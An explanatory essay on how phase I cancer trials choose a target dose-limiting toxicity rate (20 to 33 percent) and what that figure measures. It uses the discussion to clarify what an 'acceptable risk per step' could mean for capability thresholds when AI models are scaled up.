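# Choosing a target toxicity rate in dose escalation, and an acceptable risk per step in AI scaling

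## Dose escalation and the risks it puts numbers on

Doctors use dose escalation to find out how much of a new cancer drug people can take. A few patients receive a low dose, the doctors wait and count the severe side effects, and if there are few enough, the next patients receive more. Before the trial starts, the investigators usually decide how often severe side effects may occur at the dose they will eventually recommend. The figure is commonly between 20 and 33 percent of patients, which is high by the standards of most safety rules. Companies that build large AI models also advance in steps, and some of the abilities future models gain could be dangerous. Whether anyone could set and defend a comparable number for those steps depends on what the number in a cancer trial measures, and people use "acceptable risk" to mean several different things in those trials.

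### Patients and doses

Phase I is a drug's first test in people. Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009), in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials*, describe the usual cancer version as a small study without a control group, in patients who are still in fairly good general condition but whose cancers have progressed despite standard treatment. Heuser, Palmisiano and colleagues (2020), in *Safety and efficacy of BAY1436032 in IDH1-mutant AML*, report a fairly ordinary trial of 27 adults with an advanced form of leukaemia. Their median age was 69, and 23 had already had at least one drug treatment for the disease. Six died during the trial or within 30 days of stopping the drug, and the investigators judged that none of these deaths was caused by the drug. Widmer, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Drug-Drug Interaction Terms for Bayesian Logistic Regression Models of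 Drug Safety*, accept some toxicity because the disease is the larger danger to such patients, who are left to die of their cancer if the drug doesn't work.

When a trial starts, nobody knows how toxicity in humans depends on the dose. Investigators begin at a dose that animal studies suggest should be safe, then move up through levels they have usually fixed in advance. The percentage increases traditionally shrink as the dose rises. Le Tourneau and colleagues give them as 100 percent, then 67, 50, 40, and 30 to 35 percent, so a trial starting at 100 milligrams would go on to 200, 334, about 500 and about 700. At each level, a small group of patients called a cohort, often three people, receives the drug. Small cohorts limit how many people an excessive dose can hurt before anyone notices. Some trials finish quickly. The first trial of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, needed 18 patients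 and four dose levels, while the first trial of imatinib, a leukaemia drug, needed 83 patients and 14 levels.

Slow escalation also puts patients at risk, because those at the low doses receive a drug that may be too weak to help them and have little time to try another treatment. O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, regard it as inevitable that some patients will get too much and some too little under any design, and they add that the standard designs err mostly on the low side.

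Investigators choose the next dose after one cycle of treatment, typically three to six weeks. They base the choice on side effects because, as Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010) point out in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, a tumour takes months to show whether it is shrinking. Investigators who waited for that evidence at every dose level would take years to reach a useful dose.

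Using side effects to guide dose escalation makes sense only if they become more frequent as the dose rises. O'Quigley and Conaway justify this assumption with a simple model. In it, each patient has a threshold, the dose at which a severe side effect first appears, and would also suffer the effect at any higher dose. Thresholds differ between patients, so the probability of toxicity at a given dose is the share of patients whose thresholds lie at or below it. That share can only grow as the dose rises. For classical chemotherapy, which poisons dividing cells whether healthy or cancerous, researchers assume that the benefit grows too, so a complete absence of side effects would be a discouraging sign.

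The second assumption is weaker. Le Tourneau and colleagues note that drugs acting on a specific molecular target may work at doses that cause hardly any toxicity. In the leukaemia trial, neither the drug's effect on its target nor the patients' benefit correlated with the dose.

### What counts as a dose-limiting toxicity

Investigators count dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), which are side effects that the trial protocol defines as severe enough to weigh against raising the dose. Most protocols base this definition on a public severity scale. In the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025), grade 1 is mild, grade 2 moderate, grade 3 severe but not immediately life-threatening, grade 4 life-threatening, and grade 5 death. A shortage of platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding, is grade 3 when the count drops below 50,000 per cubic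 millimetre and grade 4 below 10,000. Fever with a severe shortage of neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria, is at least grade 3.

A typical definition of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) includes all events of grade 3 or higher, with some exceptions. Heuser and colleagues counted such events in the first 28-day cycle, apart from blood disorders, which had their own criteria. They excluded nausea that medicine could control and a few complications of leukaemia treatment that cleared up within a week. They also counted it as a DLT if a patient missed more than a fifth of the doses because of side effects. The protocol in *Carboplatin, gemcitabine, and mifepristone for advanced breast and recurrent/persistent epithelial ovarian cancer* excluded any toxicity that resolved within 72 hours and any grade 4 shortage of neutrophils that lasted less than five days without fever or infection.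 A patient could therefore have a blood count officially graded as life-threatening without having a DLT. Because the definitions differ, a DLT rate of 25 percent represents a different burden on patients in each trial.

The dose a trial recommends can depend on how a single event is classified. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the drug rViscumin in which the eleventh patient had the first DLT. The trial team later reclassified that event as something milder. If they hadn't, they would have recommended a lower dose.

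The toxicity rate also depends on the observation window, and protocols usually count only what happens in the first cycle. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* traces this habit to older chemotherapy, which tends to cause harm early. Immune drugs often cause it later. Among 576 melanoma patients on one of them, nivolumab, the median time to onset ranged from 5 weeks for skin reactions to about 15 weeks for kidney problems, well past a 28-day cycle. *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials* covers 127 patients on both older and newer drugs. Of 17 events that met the definition of a DLT, 10 occurred in the first cycle and 7 in the second to sixth. The sample is small, but if it is even roughly typical, a first-cycle rate leaves out a good part of the severe toxicity.

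### The target rate and the maximum tolerated dose

Write R(d) for the probability that a patient at dose level d has a DLT during the observation window. Write θ for the target rate, the probability of a DLT per patient that the investigators aim for at the dose they recommend. O'Quigley and Conaway define the maximum tolerated dose, or MTD, as the level for which

|R(d) − θ|

is smallest. In words, it is the available dose whose DLT probability comes closest to the target. If the dose can take any value, the MTD is simply the dose at which R(d) equals θ. In the picture of individual thresholds, θ is a percentile: at θ = 0.25 a quarter of patients have thresholds at or below the MTD. O'Quigley and Conaway list 0.2, 0.25 and 0.33 as common choices and stress that each choice makes for a different MTD. There is no "maximum tolerated dose" of a drug until someone has picked θ.

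In the rViscumin trial, raising θ by 5 percentage points would have nearly doubled the estimated toxicity of the recommended dose. The investigators aimed for 20 percent. After 37 patients, they estimated a DLT probability of 16 percent at 5,600 nanograms per kilogram of body weight and 31 percent at the next level, 6,400. The lower dose was 4 points from the target and the higher one 11, so 5,600 became the MTD. With a target of 25 percent, the same estimates would have made 6,400 the MTD, because 31 is 6 points from that target and 16 is 9 points away.

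The dose closest to the target can also carry a risk above it, as it would in the rViscumin example, and some investigators do not want that. In *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) offer the alternative of choosing the dose closest to the target but not above it. They expect this to expose fewer patients to overdoses but take longer to reach the right level. With a ceiling of 25 percent, the choice for rViscumin moves back to 5,600. Le Tourneau and colleagues define the target itself as a maximum, and they note a confusing difference in how the term MTD is used. In American trials, it is the highest level at which no more than 33 percent of patients have a DLT. In Europe and Japan, it is the lowest level at which at least 33 percent do, which makes it a dose patients do not tolerate, and investigators there recommend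 the level below.

So a reader who sees "a target of 25 percent" in a protocol has to check whether the investigators aim for a rate near 25 percent or below it. In both cases, the rate is the share of patients who have a DLT, which doctors can often reverse. Tighiouart and Rogatko note that investigators set θ lower where the DLT would be life-threatening.

### Three numbers that people call acceptable risk

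If θ = 0.25 and patients respond independently, the chance that three patients at the MTD all escape a DLT is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 percent. The chance of at least one DLT is therefore 58 percent among three patients, and 82 percent among six. A severe side effect in a cohort should be expected at the dose the trial is looking for, and it does not show that anyone broke a limit. This is also why escalation rules such as the popular 3+3 rule, which treats patients in threes, do not stop at the first DLT.

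Acceptable risk can mean the event rate at a given level. Heuser and colleagues used this meaning when they defined the MTD as the highest dose at which their model predicted DLTs in no more than 25 percent of patients.

A separate risk is that the next dose lies above the limit at all. The probability of this is the overshoot probability, and it measures the investigators' uncertainty about where the limit is. Bayesian designs make it explicit by starting from a probability distribution for the unknown quantities and updating it as patients' results come in. The best-known Bayesian design for controlling overshoot is escalation with overdose control (EWOC), which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced in 1998. After each result, the statistician recalculates the distribution of the MTD. The next patient then gets the dose at which the probability of being above the MTD equals a number fixed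 beforehand, α. If α is 0.25, one quarter of the distribution lies below the chosen dose. *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017) traces the customary value of 0.25 to the proposal by Babb and colleagues, and lists later variants in which α rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

Tighiouart and Rogatko give an interpretation of α that makes it less arbitrary than it looks. Choosing the dose this way amounts to minimising an expected loss in which a given amount of overdosing counts (1 − α)/α times as much as the same amount of underdosing. This ratio is 3 at α = 0.25, 1 at α = 0.5 (the two errors count equally) and 99 at α = 0.01. Anyone who proposes an α implicitly proposes such a ratio, so people can argue for or against the α by arguing about the ratio.

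They also describe a trial of the drug R115777, begun in 1999 at Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, with a target toxicity rate of one third. The investigators raised α from 0.3 to 0.5 during the trial. They started low because they knew little about the MTD at first, and a small α protects against a gross overdose. After 33 patients, the dose for the next one would have been 328 milligrams per square metre of body surface. Because α had reached 0.5, this dose had, by construction, an even chance of exceeding the MTD. The 95 percent interval for the MTD still ran from about 160 to 536.

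Many recent trials use a slightly different version, described by Widmer and colleagues. The target range is a DLT probability from 16 up to 33 percent, 33 percent or more is an overdose, and a dose is admissible only if the probability that it is an overdose is at most 25 percent. The overdose limit is therefore the upper edge of a range, whereas in the original design it was the target itself. This edge varies a little between trials. *A Phase Ib, open-label, dose-finding study of alpelisib in combination with paclitaxel* set it at 35 percent and required the probability of an overdose to be below 25 percent. *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437*, a trial of an antibody that directs immune cells to tumours, also used 25 percent as the limit on that probability.

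Two trials set 25 percent limits that are easy to confuse but apply to different quantities. Burnett and colleagues describe a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib in which each new patient could receive the largest dose with less than a 25 percent probability that its DLT risk exceeded 33 percent. Heuser's leukaemia trial limited the DLT rate itself, allowing DLTs in at most 25 percent of patients.

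A dose known from long experience to cause DLTs in exactly 30 percent of patients would pass the ceritinib criterion, because there is no chance that its rate exceeds 33 percent, but it would fail the leukaemia criterion. A poorly understood dose might have a 70 percent chance of a 12 percent DLT rate and a 30 percent chance of a 38 percent rate. Its average rate is about 20 percent, so it passes the leukaemia criterion, but it fails the ceritinib one because the probability of an overdose is 30 percent. The event rate measures how often patients are harmed, while the overshoot probability reflects how well doctors know the drug, so more data can reduce the overshoot probability to almost nothing without making the drug any safer. In the ceritinib trial, two of the 19 patients had DLTs, and the dose the investigators chose, 750 milligrams, had an estimated overshoot probability of 7.3 percent.

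Neither figure gives the cumulative risk, which is the probability that an event happens at least once across all the patients and dose levels in a trial. For DLTs, this is close to certainty whenever a trial reaches its target rate. For example, twelve patients at a rate of 25 percent have a 97 percent chance of at least one DLT among them. Investigators would not try to keep that probability low, because they locate the MTD by observing DLTs. The cumulative risk of an overdose is harder to calculate from α. In *GUIP1*, a paper on software for planning such trials, α bounds the expected share of patients who receive a dose above the MTD. With 20 patients and α at 0.25, that is up to five people on average. But raising 0.75 to the twentieth power would not give the chance that nobody is overdosed, because overdoses cluster. All the patients share one unknown MTD, and if it is lower than the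 model suggests, several in a row may get too much before the data correct the error.

The cumulative risk does matter for a graver event, such as death from the treatment. The National Cancer Institute reports an analysis of two decades of phase I solid-tumour trials that it sponsored, in which the risk of such a death stayed below 1 percent. If the risk were exactly 1 percent for each patient, a trial with 30 patients would have a 26 percent chance of at least one death from the treatment. This figure is unrelated to the other two quantities of about 25 percent.

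### Steps in AI capability

Developers of large AI models scale them up in stages. For each new model, they choose the computing power, data and training method, then test what the model can do. A doctor sets the dose exactly and is uncertain only about its effects, but an AI developer must first find out how capable the new model is. Two training runs of similar size can produce models with different abilities, and users may find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

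Some developers and regulators have responded by naming capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they require stronger safeguards or a halt. A threshold might be the ability to give a person with modest training real help towards a biological weapon, or to break into well-defended computer networks without human guidance. Like the MTD, it marks a line that one does not want to pass unprepared. But investigators derive the MTD from an event rate, so anyone who knows θ knows how often harm occurs at that dose. A capability threshold describes only an ability, so someone must separately estimate how much harm to expect from a model that has it.

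Each of the three quantities from the trial has a counterpart in AI scaling. The event rate at a dose level corresponds to the probability that a model with a given capability and given safeguards causes a specified harm. The trial rate is per patient over one cycle, but the AI rate could be per year of deployment or per released model, so a figure can't be interpreted without its unit. If the harm is a catastrophe that affects everyone, there is no group of separate cases in which to measure a frequency, and the "rate" is the probability of a single event.

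The overshoot probability is the easiest to apply to AI scaling, where it is the probability that the next model will exceed the capability threshold. A developer could estimate it before training by extrapolating from earlier models, and again afterwards by testing the new one. As in a trial, it does not by itself measure the risk of harm.

The per-step risk is the probability that one increase in capability leads to a specified bad event, given that none has happened so far. That condition matters little for DLTs, because a trial continues after one, but after a catastrophe there may be no next step. Per-step risks combine into the cumulative risk, the probability that the event happens at least once over a series of steps. For AI, the series includes the steps of every developer who is scaling up.

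A trial's target toxicity rate, θ, should not be substituted for the per-step risk in AI scaling, because θ is the frequency of a mostly treatable event among seriously ill people who have agreed to take part and may benefit. The per-step risk is the probability of a single event that may be irreversible, and most of the people exposed to it will not have consented.

### From crossing a threshold to harm

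Between a step up in capability and a disaster lie several other things that have to go wrong. The new model has to cross the threshold. The developer has to be unprotected when it does, either because the tests missed the crossing or because the safeguards were late or too weak. And somebody, or the model itself, has to do serious harm with the ability. The probability of harm by this route is a product:

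P(harm) = P(crossing) × P(unprotected, given crossing) × P(harm, given an unprotected crossing)

As an invented example, suppose the probability of crossing is 25 percent, the tests miss 10 percent of crossings, and the safeguards fail in 20 percent of the crossings the tests catch. The developer is then unprotected in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28 percent of crossings. If an unprotected crossing has a 2 percent chance of leading to serious harm, the probability of serious harm from this step is 0.25 × 0.28 × 0.02, or 0.14 percent.

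A developer in this position could accurately report a risk of 25 percent (crossing), 7 percent (crossing without protection) or 0.14 percent (harm). A 1 percent cap on "the risk per step" would forbid the step if it applied to crossing and allow it by a wide margin if it applied to harm, so whoever sets the cap has to specify which event it covers.

The probabilities in the product have to be conditional. For detection, the formula needs the chance that testing misses the crossing in a model that has crossed the threshold. A developer's good record of detecting dangerous abilities doesn't measure this if all the models tested were below the threshold. Testing and safeguards can also fail together. A model far above the threshold may be harder both to test properly and to contain, and a developer in a hurry may skimp on both tests and safeguards. Multiplying separately estimated averages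 would then understate the risk. The product also leaves out serious harm from a model that never crosses the threshold, which could happen if the threshold was set too high. The probability of that harm has to be added to the product.

Trials have a chain of their own, but its events come in a different order. Doctors learn that a dose is too high when patients suffer DLTs, so the harm itself is the measurement. This is tolerable because most DLTs stop short of the worst outcome. The only DLT in the leukaemia trial was a life-threatening paralysis of the bowel, on the fourth day of treatment, in a patient with a history of similar trouble. It resolved when the doctors interrupted the drug and returned when they tried the drug again, which left little doubt about the cause. AI developers want to detect a crossing before any harm occurs, so they have to rely on tests that stand in for the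 harm, and the middle link matters more for them than it does in a trial.

It matters even more when a developer plans to cross the threshold with safeguards in place, perhaps because it regards the dangerous ability as a by-product of useful ones. The probability of crossing is then 1, so a limit on that probability no longer serves a purpose. With the other invented figures unchanged, the probability of harm rises from 0.14 to 0.56 percent.

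## Why cancer trials aim for 20 to 33 percent

Storer (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trials*, noted that phase I protocols had rarely defined the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) by a precise toxicity rate. Investigators raised the dose until enough patients had severe side effects, then took that dose or the one below it as the MTD. Storer wanted to estimate the MTD from a curve fitted to all the patients' results, so he had to choose a target rate. He chose 33 percent because it seemed closest to what investigators had implicitly intended in the protocols he knew. Their intentions don't show that 33 percent is an acceptable amount of harm.

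A year later, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990), in *Continual reassessment method*, used the target to choose each patient's dose. Under their method, usually shortened to CRM, a statistician re-estimates the curve as results come in, and the next patient gets the dose whose toxicity rate is estimated to be closest to the target. They wanted to reconcile the needs of an experiment with a doctor's ordinary duties to a patient. The method works with a target of 10 percent or 40 percent, so it gives no reason to prefer a particular one.

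O'Quigley and Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, trace the usual targets of 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2 to the older practice of treating patients in threes. They say investigators raised the dose until about one patient in three had a DLT, judged that dose too toxic, and went back to the dose below, where about one patient in four or five had a DLT. They concede "some arbitrariness in the choice" and want clinicians to have a say in it.

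Storer defined the MTD by a toxicity rate of 33 percent, but O'Quigley and Zohar describe 33 percent as the rate at which investigators moved to a lower dose. A trial that aims for 33 percent today may therefore be aiming for a dose that the earlier doctors whose practice it follows thought too high.

The customary figure also varies with the statistical method. *Phase I Clinical Trial Design*, by Rubinstein and Simon of the National Cancer Institute, gives it as 20 to 30 percent for trials that fit a curve as Storer proposed and 15 to 25 percent for the CRM. The choice of method is unlikely to change how much toxicity patients can bear. Later Bayesian trials use a range of 16 to 33 percent, whose ends are close to one patient in six and two in six. Those counts decide whether a 3+3 trial raises the dose or stops, so the range probably also comes from that rule.

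### Two protocols and their reasons

Vairy, Le Teuff and colleagues (2020), in *Phase I study of vinblastine in combination with nilotinib*, set a target of 20 percent and called it conservative. Their 35 patients were children and young people with low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. The median age was seven, and half had been diagnosed more than five years earlier. These tumours often come back, so a child may need several treatments. This one could last for twelve 28-day cycles, and the investigators wanted a dose that children could tolerate for that long. They estimated an 18 percent probability of a DLT at the recommended dose, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 29 percent.

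Bauman, Ohr and colleagues (2020), in *Phase I Study of Ficlatuzumab and Cetuximab*, aimed for a dose with a rate of dose-limiting toxicity close to 33 percent but not above it. They treated adults with advanced head and neck cancer, nearly all of whom had stopped responding to cetuximab. Half of such patients die within six months once the standard drugs have failed. The paper gives a statistical reason for its design. The investigators chose a rule from the "k-in-a-row" family because it performed better than alternatives such as the 3+3 rule, and they set k to 2 to target 33 percent. They did not cite the patients' poor prognosis, which would have been a natural reason to accept more toxicity.

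Storer described a simple rule in which investigators raise the dose after two patients in a row without toxicity and lower it after any toxicity. The dose settles where moves up and down are equally likely. If p is the toxicity rate there, then (1 − p)² = ½, which makes p about 29 percent. Requiring one patient without toxicity instead of two gives a rate of 50 percent, and requiring three in a row gives 21 percent. The rule therefore offers only a few targets, and the two-patient version comes closest to 33 percent.

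The two trials also counted different events as DLTs. If a patient had a platelet count of 40,000 per cubic millimetre for ten days but did not bleed, the children's trial would have recorded a DLT, because a count below 75,000 for more than a week qualified. The head and neck trial would not have, because it counted a shortage of that grade only if the patient bled. On this point at least, the children's trial was stricter than a comparison of 20 with 33 percent suggests.

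### The clinical argument

Investigators seldom set out a full argument for accepting this much toxicity, but its parts appear in the literature on trial design. Higher doses give patients a better chance of benefit. Some severe side effects at least show that the drug is active. The patients are gravely ill, have few other options and have consented. Doctors can usually reverse a DLT by interrupting the drug. Anyone who accepts these points will suspect that a dose without DLTs is too low, and will look for a rate high enough to indicate activity but low enough for patients to tolerate.

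The belief that benefit rises with dose has some support even among recent drugs. *Relationship Between Response and Dose in Published, Contemporary Phase I Oncology Trials* reviews single-drug trials from 2015 to 2018 and matches doses to responses (tumours shrinking by a set amount) for 2,506 patients. Of those who received up to 40 percent of the dose their trial eventually recommended, 12 percent responded. The share was 17 percent between 41 and 80 percent of the recommended dose, 23 percent around the recommended dose, and 29 percent above 120 percent of it. The trials did not assign these patients to doses at random, and different drugs contribute to different dose bands, so part of the rise may come from which drugs happened to reach high doses.

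Some classes of drug fit it much less well. In the lowest dose band, 21 percent of patients responded to small-molecule targeted drugs and 19 percent to immunotherapies, against 5 percent for targeted antibodies and 4 percent for cell therapies. Around the recommended dose, 23 percent of patients responded across all classes. So small molecules and immunotherapies seem to achieve most of their effect at less than half the recommended dose, though a firm conclusion would need the figures for each class at every dose. According to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology*, small molecules and antibodies in general usually reach their maximum response before their maximum toxicity.

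O'Quigley and Zohar acknowledge that a DLT can both show that a dose is high enough to do harm and stand in for evidence that it is high enough to work. Since investigators record only this one kind of event, they choose a single rate as satisfactory. A much higher rate would be too toxic, and a much lower one would suggest too little effect on the tumour. Liu and Yuan (2013), in *Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials*, likewise call it a standard assumption that efficacy increases with toxicity.

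The head and neck trial is a small counterexample. None of its patients had a DLT, yet two of the twelve with assessable tumours had confirmed responses, one at each dose level. *MC-Keyboard* (Jiang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) points out that mild side effects are common and DLTs relatively rare with targeted drugs and immunotherapies. If DLTs are rare at every useful dose, a trial targeting a 25 percent rate will keep escalating past those doses. It may also miss the harm that matters most to patients on long treatments. *Explicit underdose control based on toxicity* (Frankel, Garrett‐Mayer and Krailo, 2022) notes that in some settings a dose may already be too high if every patient has moderate toxicity and nobody has a DLT.

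Gravely ill patients can reasonably accept more risk than healthy people should, but their illness doesn't determine the target rate. The head and neck patients had months to live, and many of the children with glioma had years. The patients or their parents consented, and could have consented just as validly to a trial that aimed for 10 percent. Illness and consent make a high target permissible, but the reason to prefer one has to be that the more toxic dose benefits patients more, which depends on the relation between dose and response.

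Most DLTs are reversible, but protocols often exclude the most easily reversible events from the definition, so those that remain are worse than the average severe side effect. Severity can also rise with frequency. Rubinstein and Simon cite simulations in which the original CRM too often treated patients two or more dose levels above the MTD, where DLTs might be more serious as well as more common.

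Treatment also kills some patients. *N of 1 case reports of exceptional responders* reports 15 treatment-related deaths, or 0.5 percent, in first-in-human studies from 2002 to 2012, which is consistent with the rate of under 1 percent in the National Cancer Institute's trials. Severe and life-threatening side effects were about equally frequent with targeted drugs (36.5 percent) and classical chemotherapy (35.9 percent), but treatment killed 0.4 percent of patients on targeted drugs and 1.1 percent on chemotherapy. Limiting how often severe side effects occur therefore doesn't determine how often they are fatal. The exact ratio between the two death rates is uncertain, since there were only nine deaths in one group and six in the other.

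### A target as an exchange rate

Anyone who sets a target accepts some number of DLTs for the sake of some number of responses. A made-up drug shows how the one turns into the other. Suppose doctors can give it at any dose d between 0 and 1. The probability of a DLT is d², which starts low and climbs ever more steeply, and the probability of a response is 0.6d. Let a response be worth b and a DLT cost c, in any common unit. The expected value of treating one patient at dose d is then

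b × 0.6d − c × d²

At low doses, a small increase adds more benefit than harm, and at high doses it's the other way round. The best dose lies where the two additions are equal. The first term grows at a rate of 0.6b and the second at a rate of 2cd, so the best dose is

d = 0.3 × b/c

and the DLT rate at that dose, which is the target these values imply, is

θ = 0.09 × (b/c)²

If a response is worth as much as avoiding one DLT, b/c is 1 and the target is 9 percent. If it is worth 5/3 as much, the target is 25 percent. The table lists more values.

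| Worth of a response, in DLTs (b/c) | Best dose | DLT rate at that dose (θ) | Response rate at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.225 | 5% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 20% | 27% |
| 5/3 | 0.50 | 25% | 30% |
| 1.9 | 0.57 | 32% | 34% |

For this drug, almost the whole customary range of targets corresponds to valuing a response at between 1.5 and 1.9 DLTs. Because the ratio is squared, modest disagreements about values produce large disagreements about targets. If one oncologist values a response at 1 DLT and another at 1.5, the first should aim for 9 percent and the second for 20.

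The best target depends on the drug's response and toxicity curves as much as on anyone's values. If the drug were half as effective, with a response probability of 0.3d, and the ratio stayed at 5/3, the best dose would fall to 0.25 and the target to about 6 percent. An investigator who uses 25 percent for both drugs therefore can't be applying the same values to both. In phase I, nobody knows the response curve yet. That is a practical reason to use a conventional target, but it also means the target can't be based on a considered trade-off between benefit and harm for that drug.

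A plateau has a larger effect. Suppose the response probability rises as before up to a dose of 0.3, where it is 18 percent, and then stays flat, roughly as is thought to happen with many targeted drugs. For anyone who thinks a response is worth at least one DLT, the best dose is now 0.3 and the target DLT rate is 9 percent. The target stays at 9 percent even if a response is worth ten or a hundred DLTs, because higher doses produce no more responses. A trial that still aimed for 25 percent would go up to a dose of 0.5 and cause 16 extra DLTs per 100 patients with no additional responses.

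### What oncologists prefer

For *Untenable dosing*, Frankel, Chung and colleagues (2020) surveyed 78 medical oncologists, 69 percent of whom had been a principal investigator on a phase I trial. Of those who answered, 87 percent preferred a dose that causes severe toxicity in only 5 to 10 percent of patients. Many see similar rates in their clinics, as 58 percent said that 10 percent of patients or fewer have severe toxicity in the first cycle of standard outpatient treatments. A new drug that hit a 25 percent target would be much more toxic than the drugs these doctors already prescribe.

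Under the invented curves above, preferring a toxicity rate of 5 to 10 percent would mean valuing a response at roughly 0.75 to 1.05 DLTs. But the oncologists may not value responses that way. They may have been thinking of drugs with a plateau, or expected responses to be rarer than 0.6d implies. To turn their preference into a target, we would need to know how much benefit they would give up for lower toxicity.

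The survey also bears on the argument that grave illness justifies a high target. Of the respondents, 78 percent said higher toxicity is acceptable where a cure is more likely, but patients in a typical phase I trial have little prospect of a cure. Frankel, Garrett-Mayer and Krailo similarly conclude that a statistical rule against too low a dose still makes sense mainly for short treatments meant to cure. Patients who have run out of options may have the least to lose, but they are in some ways the wrong population for a high target because they also have the least to gain.

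Another finding undermines the idea that a trial measures one fixed rate. In an example in the survey, 62 percent of the doctors changed which patients they enrolled based on the toxicity seen so far. If doctors enrol fitter patients after seeing a lot of toxicity, the DLT rate falls even though the dose hasn't changed. The dose that causes DLTs in 25 percent of patients is then higher for the later patients than for the earlier ones, and it may be too high for those who receive the drug in ordinary practice.

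Frankel and colleagues conclude that targets are rarely well supported. They find that the most common target conflicts with both the toxicity of most drugs in use and what investigators want, and that it can lead trials to pursue unacceptable doses. They would restrict designs with a target rate to settings where someone has justified the target and explained how it relates to the dose for phase II, the next stage of testing. The 2022 commentary states more flatly that no clinical data support any target DLT rate.

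The survey is small, and a doctor's preference isn't evidence about what is best for patients. But the claim that targets lack a justification doesn't depend on the survey. Storer's reason for 33 percent, O'Quigley and Zohar's reason for all three customary figures, and the head and neck trial's reason for its target all concern custom or statistical convenience. The children's trial, however, had a clinical reason for setting its target at the bottom of the customary range.

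### Replies in defence of the usual targets

Defenders can answer that a target means little apart from the definition of a DLT, so a preference about "severe toxicity" does not show whether a 25 percent DLT rate is acceptable. For example, *A Dose-Finding Trial for Hyperthermic Intraperitoneal Cisplatin in Gynecological Cancer Patients* describes a trial of heated chemotherapy circulated inside the abdomen, with a target of 20 percent. Other studies of the procedure had reported perforated organs and kidney failure that needed emergency dialysis, so the trial's safety board recommended counting events as DLTs from grade 3 rather than from grade 4. If 20 percent of patients at some dose had an event of at least grade 3 and 5 percent had one of at least grade 4, that dose would be the MTD under the board's definition. Under the alternative, investigators with the same target would keep raising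 the dose.

Investigators also disagree about how to define a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). For *Defining dose-limiting toxicity for phase 1 trials of molecularly targeted agents* (2014), Paoletti, Le Tourneau and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 400 investigators who had published phase I reports, and 65 completed it. Most wanted a broader definition than the traditional one. Of those who responded, 87 percent favoured watching for DLTs beyond the first cycle, 92 percent would count side effects that force a substantial dose reduction, and 70 percent thought moderate toxicity relevant. They didn't agree on which moderate side effects to include. Each of these changes would raise the DLT rate recorded at a given dose, so a trial that adopted them and kept its 25 percent target would end up at a lower dose.

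This reply is correct, but it doesn't support the usual targets. DLTs are generally the more worrying severe toxicities, because protocols exclude events that pass quickly. Doctors who want no more than 10 percent of patients to have any severe toxicity should, if anything, want a DLT rate below that. And if a target's meaning depends so heavily on how DLTs are defined, it is hard to see why trials with very different definitions keep arriving at the same few numbers.

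Another defence is that the target is only meant to be approximate. Liu and Yuan, whose designs need a target, write that it is "often a rough guess", and that a dose reasonably near it will still interest the investigator. A trial of ordinary size is too small to measure the toxicity rate precisely anyway. O'Quigley and Zohar simulated one with a target of 20 percent and a true DLT rate of 22 percent at the correct dose. After 16 patients, the estimate for that dose was 21 percent, but the 90 percent confidence interval ran from 7 to 39 percent, which included all three customary targets.

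A rough target is good enough only within limits. For a target of 25 percent, Liu and Yuan suggest designing the trial to distinguish the target from 15 percent and from 35 percent, and not worrying about smaller differences. The 5 to 10 percent that the oncologists preferred is outside that range. Even if both targets are rough guesses, aiming for 8 percent will usually lead to a different dose than aiming for 25 percent.

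The strongest reply is that a dose that is too low also harms people, and can harm many outside the trial. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* warns that a dose below the true MTD may be less effective and so lead to a negative result in phase II or III. A company may then abandon a drug that would have helped thousands of people at a higher dose. A few more DLTs, most of them treatable, among thirty trial participants could be acceptable if they help avoid that loss.

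The strength of this reply again depends on whether a higher dose works better. The hybrid-design paper bases its case on the claim that most responses occur at 80 to 120 percent of the MTD. In the review of trials from 2015 to 2018, 272 of the 495 responses with a known dose fell into a similar band around the recommended dose, but nearly half of the patients were in that band too, which explains much of the clustering. The reply is a good one where benefit keeps rising with dose, as in classical chemotherapy, but patients lose little or no benefit from a lower dose where the benefit levels off. Investigators can also guard against underdosing by measuring the drug's effect on its biological target or by carrying several doses into the next trial.

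### What happens in completed trials

In *Adaptive dose-finding studies*, Iasonos and O'Quigley (2014) reviewed 53 trials, published between 2003 and 2013, in which a statistical model guided the escalation. The average DLT rate was 18 percent, which is below the usual targets, but that average includes patients at every dose level. Only 39 percent of patients received the dose that the trial identified as the MTD, and many of the others received less. The average therefore measures how much toxicity participants experienced during escalation, and can't show whether the recommended doses hit the target.

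At the levels above the MTD, the average rate was 36 percent, so patients who received too much in these trials had about twice the average risk of a DLT. The overdoses were mostly moderate, which is reassuring. But 36 percent is very close to the 33 percent that Storer used to define the MTD, so the same level of toxicity can be the goal in one trial and an overdose in another.

Estimates of the chance of benefit behind a target toxicity rate can differ by a factor of four depending on how one averages. *Relationship Between Response and Dose in Published, Contemporary Phase I Oncology Trials* reports a median response rate of 5 percent across 175 trials. With an average DLT rate of 18 percent, a response would have to be worth more than three and a half DLTs for the participants, taken together, to come out ahead. However, a few trials with very effective drugs hardly affect a median. Pooling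 the patients whose dose the reviewers knew gives 495 responses among 2,506 people, or 20 percent, and at that rate a response has to be worth only about nine tenths of a DLT. Both calculations are rough, because they combine figures from different sets of trials and ignore every benefit short of a response.

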